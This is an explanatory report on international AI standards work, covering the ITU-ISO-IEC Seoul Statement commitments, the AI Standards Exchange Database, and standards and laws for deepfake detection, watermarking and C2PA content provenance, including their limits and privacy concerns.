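ITU, ISO and IEC first promised to "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions" in their standards. This means taking into account that the effects of an AI system depend on where and how people use it. Software that reads scans well in a university hospital may do badly in a rural clinic with older equipment. New or revised standards that require tests in the conditions of actual use would show that the organisations had kept this promise.

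The commitment on human rights is weaker, because it is only to "deepen the understanding" of how rights and standards affect each other, which a workshop could fulfil. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) called the Statement an important first step and said that the task now was to translate it into concrete standards. It listed faults that can result when standards neglect rights, such as biometric standards without safeguards against bias. It also said that some existing AI standards defer to "applicable legal requirements", which protect people better in some countries than in others. A corrected clause in one of these standards would be good evidence of progress, as would a rule that committees must assess a proposal's effects on human rights before approving it. OHCHR found in 2023 that standards bodies rarely made such assessments.

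The organisations also undertook to strengthen an "inclusive, dynamic multistakeholder community". To check this, an outsider would need yearly figures on who attends the meetings and who drafts the texts, by country and type of organisation. Cho said in Geneva that more than a third of SC 42's roughly 60 members come from developing countries, which is a starting point, but a national body can be a member without sending anyone to draft. The three organisations describe their processes as already inclusive in the text accompanying this commitment, so it is hard to tell what they intend to change.

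The last commitment is to "enhance public-private collaboration on AI capacity building", which mostly means training. It is the easiest commitment to measure and to exaggerate, since any organisation can count enrolments. A better sign would be officials later using a standard in a public tender or submitting a proposal to a committee after taking a course. According to ITU's *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026*, training based on standards was to become part of the database during 2026.

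There was little public follow-up in 2026. Onoe's office sent a report on the summit to the ITU's standardization advisory group for its January meeting, but the report describes the event and reproduces the Statement without giving a plan for carrying it out. Onoe mentioned neither the Statement nor a third summit in his account of AI for Good 2026. ITU (2025) had described the summits as annual, but there appears to have been no 2026 edition. The work of the focus group on AI agents partly fits the first commitment, but the group is a response to the spread of agents, so it is weak evidence that the Statement changed anything.

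### The AI Standards Exchange Database

The ITU set up the database on behalf of the three organisations. The first entries came from all three, along with IEEE and the IETF. By July 2026 the database also included standards from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), according to Onoe.

ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* lists more than 870 entries, up from more than 700 at its launch. Like ITU's own counts, this total includes drafts, technical reports and guides, and some of the additions may be older documents from new contributors.

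Each entry gives the document's title, type, date and status, the body and committee responsible for it, and an abstract. Other fields record details such as whether there is open-source code. Users can sort entries by industry, application, use case and "human-AI activity", which is the human task that the AI system automates. The database links to documents rather than storing them. Readers can download the document from the linked page or find out there how to get it, which may mean buying it.

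Britain's AI Standards Hub, a partner in the project, has its own database of more than 500 AI standards, with its own filters. Anyone looking for a standard therefore has at least two catalogues to search, although Jamoussi said the partners had discussed how to avoid duplicating work. Gaskell told the launch panel that, according to user feedback, the British database had improved awareness and understanding of AI standards. This is encouraging, but the claim comes from a government that funds the Hub, and it does not show that the database helped anyone choose a better standard.

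### A search by a health regulator

Suppose a regulator in a small country has to decide whether hospitals may use software that looks for cancer in scans. An official could filter the database for international standards in the health industry. A similar search that Jamoussi demonstrated at the launch returned three IEEE standards related to AI for health. The official should also check each result's status, because a draft may change or, like the ITU's X.2210 on watermarking, fail to win approval.

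The health filter could also exclude useful standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which applies to organisations in any industry. The official would do better to run a second search, without the filter, for general standards on risk, testing and management.

ITU Recommendations are free to download, but ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, and IEEE sells many of its own. The University of Delaware Library's engineering guide *BMEG360* explains that summaries are usually free to view but individuals typically have to buy the full text. A regulator with a small budget may therefore have to choose a standard from its abstract, which is unlikely to show how many scans a test requires or which patients they must come from.

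The fields that the ITU describes do not record how well a standard works, how many manufacturers follow it or whether any other regulator accepts it. If two of the results set different tests for the same software, the official would have to compare the full texts or ask colleagues abroad which one they use. Gill described much the same confusion, although the documents are now easier to find. The database provides a version of the register that the advisory body proposed, and an empty search result may point to a gap, but the database does not evaluate the standards. At the launch, Metzger called it a "stepping stone" and said that the real test would be what standards achieve in practice.

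The ITU could make the database more useful without judging other organisations' work, for example by adding a field that names the regulators and public buyers that cite each standard. It planned for a committee of the contributing standards bodies to oversee the database's fields and updates. Those bodies might hesitate to publish this information because it would show which of their standards nobody uses.

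## Standards for recognising deepfakes and tracing where media came from

In March 2025 Lamanauskas presented standards work on deepfakes and content provenance as technical support against misinformation and disinformation. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that pass for genuine recordings. Content provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and how it changed. The ITU, ISO and IEC coordinate the work through a forum called the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS).

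### How AMAS works

AMAS began at a workshop on deepfakes and watermarking that the ITU held in Geneva on 31 May 2024. According to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, the workshop's main outcome was a decision to create the forum under the World Standards Cooperation. ITU's *Terms of reference for AI and multimedia authenticity standards collaboration* tasks it with mapping existing standards, finding gaps, advising governments and hosting discussion between standards bodies. AMAS can send suggested improvements to the committees that write standards, but it does not write or approve standards itself.

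Its chair is Alessandra Sala, who directs AI and data science at the stock-image company Shutterstock. A technical group does the mapping, a communication group publicises the standards bodies' work, and a policy group deals with governments. Other participants include Microsoft, Germany's Fraunhofer research institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (Sala, 2025, *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity*).

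The technical group's leaders are Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Touradj Ebrahimi, a Swiss-based professor who heads the JPEG committee. Adobe helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and Ebrahimi's committee wrote JPEG Trust. C2PA's standard and JPEG Trust are the two best-known provenance standards, so both leaders know the field they are mapping well but also have a stake in it.

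### Provenance records

C2PA is the name of both an industry coalition and its specification, which lets a camera or program attach a signed history to a file. A camera that supports it records facts such as the time and the device, along with a cryptographic hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one pixel changes. The camera signs this record with a private key, a secret number it holds, and attaches a certificate linking the signer to the matching public key. The certificates follow X.509, an ITU standard also used to secure websites.

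To check the picture, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses the public key to test the signature and checks that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. The hashes differ if someone has altered the picture, and if the forger also rewrites the record to match, the signature check fails.

JPEG Trust adds a way to judge such a record. The user sets a "trust profile" and the software compares the file with it. A newspaper's profile might require a signature from a known make of camera, while an insurer's might also require a location. The evidence can include provenance, fact-checks and the results of detection software, according to the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*, a bilingual edition of AMAS's map of the field.

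A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the scene is genuine. A photographer can stage an event, or point a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake. A camera can also be made to sign a picture it did not take. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6III after a user did this, and the company then revoked the certificates it had issued.

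Records attached to files also don't help during a live call. *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025) cites a case in which fraudsters used deepfake video to trick a finance employee into transferring millions of dollars. This happened on a video conference, so the employee had no file to inspect. A draft ITU standard, H.MMAUTH, would have the sender sign the video stream itself and the recipient get the public key from an independent third party. This might help if both sides' software supported it.

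### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is stored in the picture itself rather than in a record that can become detached. An image generator can shift the brightness of thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern set by a secret key. Software that has the key measures how closely a picture matches the pattern. The small shifts add up in a marked picture, while the differences in an unmarked one mostly cancel out, so a strong match is unlikely to be chance. Because the pattern is spread across the whole image, enough of it may survive compression or cropping to be detected.

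Heavy editing or running a picture through another AI model can destroy its watermark. A forger might also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. One company's software usually cannot read another's watermark, a problem a shared standard could solve. The ITU's draft guidelines, X.2210, did not win approval in June 2026.

Detectors can work on images that have no record or watermark. Developers train a model on large collections of genuine and synthetic images so that it learns statistical differences between them, for example in texture or noise. The model gives each new image a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the software flags an image. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine pictures. The differences change as generators improve, so developers have to keep retraining the model. Buttle and Parokkil call this a "back and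 forth war" with people who try to evade detection.

### One photograph from camera to screenshot

If a journalist photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA, the picture gets a signed record of its origin. It probably has no watermark, since the makers of AI generators are the main users of watermarks. A good deepfake detector should give it a low score.

The journalist crops and brightens the picture. If the editing program supports C2PA, it adds a second record that lists the changes, contains a new hash and refers back to the camera's record. A program without C2PA support may delete the camera's record or leave it with a hash that no longer matches the file. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not whether the journalist trimmed the sky or added a body to the water.

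The newspaper then posts the picture on a social network, which shrinks and recompresses it. The old hash no longer matches the smaller file, and many platforms discard the record along with other hidden data. A reader takes a screenshot and sends it to friends. The screenshot is a new file with no history, even though it shows a genuine photograph.

C2PA allows a publisher to embed a watermark that points to a stored copy of the media's provenance record. The watermark could survive screenshotting and compression, so someone who has only a screenshot can find the original and compare the two by eye. A deepfake detector can also analyse a screenshot, but each round of compression removes some of the fine detail it relies on.

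A commercial generator used to make a fake picture of the same flood may attach a record and add a watermark, and the watermark may survive a screenshot and show that the picture is fake. Someone running an open model on their own computer can leave out both. Software that checks for records or watermarks then couldn't distinguish the fake screenshot from the genuine one, and only a detector could estimate which was fake.

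### Why detection alone is weak

A detector's result is less useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 10,000 (1%) are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine images. It therefore flags 9,500 fakes and 49,500 genuine images, so only 16% of the 59,000 flagged images are fake. It also misses 500 fakes.

There are more false alarms than fakes because 99 of every 100 images are genuine. Cutting the error rate on genuine images to 0.5% would reduce the false alarms to 4,950, but about a third of the flags would still be wrong. If the platform labelled every flagged image as fake, it would wrongly tell thousands of people that their photographs were fake.

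A detector's flags are much more often right when people already have reason to suspect the images. If fact-checkers run the original detector on 1,000 doubtful images and half are fake, it flags 475 fakes and 25 genuine images, so 95% of its flags are right. This is a reason to aim detection at likely targets. TikTok has introduced a deepfake detection tool for public figures (Euronews, *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures*, 2026). Impersonators have more reason to impersonate a politician than to impersonate an ordinary user, so the share of fakes is probably higher among videos that show politicians.

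Even a small error rate matters in a courtroom. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could challenge American courts, and that judges are considering changes to the rules of evidence. Few cases have come to light so far. Courts can also question the person who took a picture and find out who has handled it since, which someone scrolling on a phone cannot do.

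### What AMAS has published

AMAS launched its first two papers on 11 July 2025, according to a press release in EEJournal (2025). One maps technical standards and the other advises governments. Staff of the ITU, ISO and IEC prepared both, and neither went through those bodies' formal approval.

The technical paper has 34 numbered entries, although ITU gives the total as "over 35". It sorts them into five categories (provenance, trust and authenticity, identifiers for media files, declarations of rights, and watermarking) and has another column for everything else. An entry can belong to several categories, and JPEG Trust's core standard belongs to all five. The rights category includes ways for creators to keep their work out of AI training, which has little to do with deepfakes.

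Only 21 of the entries were finished documents, and a few of those are not standards in the usual sense, such as a 2012 review of watermarking for medical images. The summaries are also thin. Eight of them, on subjects from audio identifiers to copy protection for e-books, repeat the same sentence about making content easy to identify and retrieve. The map helps readers find out what exists, but an engineer could not use it to choose between two standards.

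Although finding gaps is one of AMAS's main tasks, the paper does not list them. Its conclusions call for work on overlapping standards, compatibility between systems, and new watermarking techniques for synthetic media. Its entries suggest a more specific gap, because only one, the ITU draft H.VADS, gives criteria for assessing detection services, and it covers only video. The paper lists no equivalent for audio that a bank, for example, could use to test software for spotting cloned voices.

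The map is also relevant to Lamanauskas's claim that standards are fast. C2PA, an industry coalition, published the first version of its specification in January 2022. ISO was still working on its own version, ISO 22144, when AMAS published the map three and a half years later. C2PA moved faster than ISO, although ISO's approval could make governments more willing to cite the specification.

Buttle and Parokkil wrote the policy paper after AMAS studied rules and practices in 60 countries, according to ITU. They identify gaps in regulation, including the lack of clear laws on synthetic media in many countries and the lack of cross-border agreement on penalties. They advise governments to plan for prevention, detection and response. Prevention includes labels, watermarks, provenance records and public education, while response includes penalties and a way for people to contest decisions. The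 paper also provides checklists and a table of options for deciding what to regulate and how strictly.

ITU also reports recommendations that governments take part in standards work, consider international standards when they test new rules, and pay attention to privacy and bias. Much of this is sensible but general. Buttle and Parokkil want governments to prioritise internationally agreed standards that come from open processes with many kinds of participants. That is reasonable, but Parokkil works for ISO, and the advice favours the organisations that produced the paper.

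AMAS followed these with two reports in 2026, one comparing how regions regulate generative AI and the other updating the technical paper. In *Building trust in AI-generated media*, Sala writes that the updated paper strengthens the basis for standards to work together worldwide, but she does not name the remaining gaps. Her most definite advice is that laws on AI and deepfakes should formally include media literacy, the skills to question and check what one sees. She prefers this to relying only on enforcement and removing posts, because it leaves people free to speak. She also accepts that neither detection tools nor regulation can solve the problem alone.

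### Whether platforms keep the records

More media now carries a record of its origin from the moment it is created. Google's Pixel 10 phones, which went on sale in 2025, attach Content Credentials, the public name for C2PA records, to every photograph taken with their camera app. The weak point is how platforms handle these records. In October 2025 the Washington Post took a deepfake video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it did so in the video's description.

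The test used a single video, and platforms may have changed their practice since. The result is still serious for C2PA, because the platforms had a working record to read and most made no visible use of it. Resizing the video is a weak excuse, because a platform could check the record when the file arrives and then sign a new one for the smaller version, as an editing program does.

The more likely obstacle is that social platforms have little motive to label media. Buttle and Parokkil observe that these platforms put engagement ahead of accuracy, and a label that makes a popular video less exciting does not increase engagement. A law might change this, but a better technical standard would not.

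### Labelling laws in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obvious art and satire. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but legislators gave generators already on the market a few extra months to add the marks.

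Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) appeared five days before that date, and the question in its title is fair. The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable and robust as far as technically feasible, but it does not specify a format, so watermarks, metadata and digital fingerprints are all possible. The first draft of an EU code of practice, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking because no single technique is enough. Criminals will ignore these requirements, and Buttle and Parokkil are concerned that the Act does not explicitly class deceptive deepfakes as high-risk.

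The Act's marking duty also falls on the companies that make the generators, so it does not stop a social network from discarding the mark. California has tried to close that gap with a law its governor signed in October 2025. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it out. The law covers data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. It therefore gives legal force to a voluntary standard, which makes formal recognition of C2PA more valuable.

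China has gone further than the EU. Its 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" required platforms to label AI-generated content, as Buttle and Parokkil note. More detailed measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add labels that people can see or hear, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the provider.

Chinese platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform says that it may be AI-generated. If the platform's only evidence is traces it detected itself, it describes the content as suspected to be AI-generated. This wording is sensible because it does not present a detector's score as proof.

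China set its own format for hidden labels without waiting for the ITU or ISO to agree on one. A company that sells an image generator in both China and Europe may therefore need two kinds of label, and a platform elsewhere may be unable to read either. A common format would save work and make labels more useful across borders. These benefits are a better argument for international standards than speed, because no national law can provide them.

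### The privacy objection

A provenance record can endanger the person who took the photo or video. Someone who films police violence at a protest may need to prove that the video is genuine, but a record of the time, place and device could help the police find them. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in AMAS, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that generative AI was undermining the credibility of evidence and making genuine documentation harder to distinguish from synthetic content.

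Supporters of C2PA can reply that the specification does not require a record to name the photographer. The certificate can identify the maker of the camera or software, and the user can leave out the location or remove it later. AMAS's terms of reference also mention users' privacy. These are good answers to the claim that provenance always means surveillance, but whether they hold depends on what governments and platforms require. Buttle and Parokkil list Indian rules that require originators to be traceable and a Brazilian bill that would make users verify their identity. They also see the lack of a globally accepted digital identity framework as an obstacle to trust, though an activist might see it as protection.

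Leaving information out also carries a risk, because audiences may come to treat a missing record as a sign of forgery. They would then doubt the activist who removed it for safety and the witness whose old phone never made one. Software can reduce this risk by reporting a missing record as "unknown" rather than as a warning, and newsrooms can continue to verify such footage by speaking to witnesses and comparing it with other pictures of the same place.
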